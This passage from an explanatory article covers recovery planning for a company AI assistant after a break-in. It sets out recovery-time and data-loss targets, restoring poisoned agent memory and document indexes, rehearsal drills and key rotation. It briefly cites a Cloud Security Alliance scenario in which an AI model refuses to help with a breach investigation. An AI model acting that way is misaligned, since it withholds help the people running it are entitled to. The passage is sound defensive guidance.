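A recovery-time target is how soon a component must work again. A data-loss target is how much recent data the company can afford to lose. RockCyber recommends setting both for the models, training data and live data that matter most, and having someone with control of the budget sign them. Possible targets for the company assistant are:

| Component | Working again within | Recent data it can lose | Preparation |
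|---|---|---|---|
| AI gateway | 12 hours | One day of settings | Recorded digests, reviewed settings and a list of secrets |
| Orders database | 4 hours | 5 minutes | Continuous backups under a separate account |
| Document index | 24 hours | One day of edits | Versioned documents and a tested indexing program |
| Agent memory | 3 days | One day of notes | Nightly protected backups and a record of each note's source |
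| Refund model | 2 days | One month of training | Earlier checkpoints with protected hashes |

Nightly backups alone don't guarantee that a company will lose at most one day of data in a break-in. In the example, restoring the 1 March backup leaves the company without 26 days of notes until the team checks them and adds them back. If the company had kept only two weeks of backups, it would have had no clean copy. It therefore needs a second data-loss target for attacks that go unnoticed, and backups that go back far enough to meet it.

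The slowest chain of steps determines when the whole assistant can reopen. Suppose copying the evidence takes 4 hours, rebuilding the containers 10, replacing the keys 3 and testing 6. The memory audit takes 16 hours but can run on a copy during the rebuild and key replacement. Recovery then takes 4 + 16 + 6 = 26 hours, and a faster rebuild wouldn't shorten it. Reopening with an empty memory would skip the audit and take 4 + 10 + 3 + 6 = 23 hours.

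### Rehearsing the recovery

RockCyber suggests an exercise that begins after the damage, for example with a poisoned index. The team skips detection, times the recovery to a known-good state and notes each step that delays it. For the company assistant, staff could restore a backup to an isolated cluster, rebuild the gateway by digest and have someone plant a harmless false note for the auditors to find.

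Companies should also practise replacing keys. SANS asks how long a company would need to rotate every credential and when it last did so "for real rather than on paper". If a company rotates keys one production system at a time, it can find forgotten programs that still depend on old keys while the rest of the company keeps working.

In July, the Cloud Security Alliance advised organisations to test recovery from known-good images within a month and run an exercise for AI agents within a quarter. Its suggested scenarios include several serious breaches at once and an AI model that refuses to help with the investigation.

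Companies will have to develop much of this themselves. RockCyber found only two recovery products in a catalogue of about 239 AI security products. That count understates the tools available, because ordinary backup software can copy an agent's memory or a document index. But companies still have to decide which copy is clean and trace what the agent did with the bad data, including any emails it sent or refunds it paid. RockCyber recommends listing every outside system the agent can change, how to undo each action, and how long undoing it would take.
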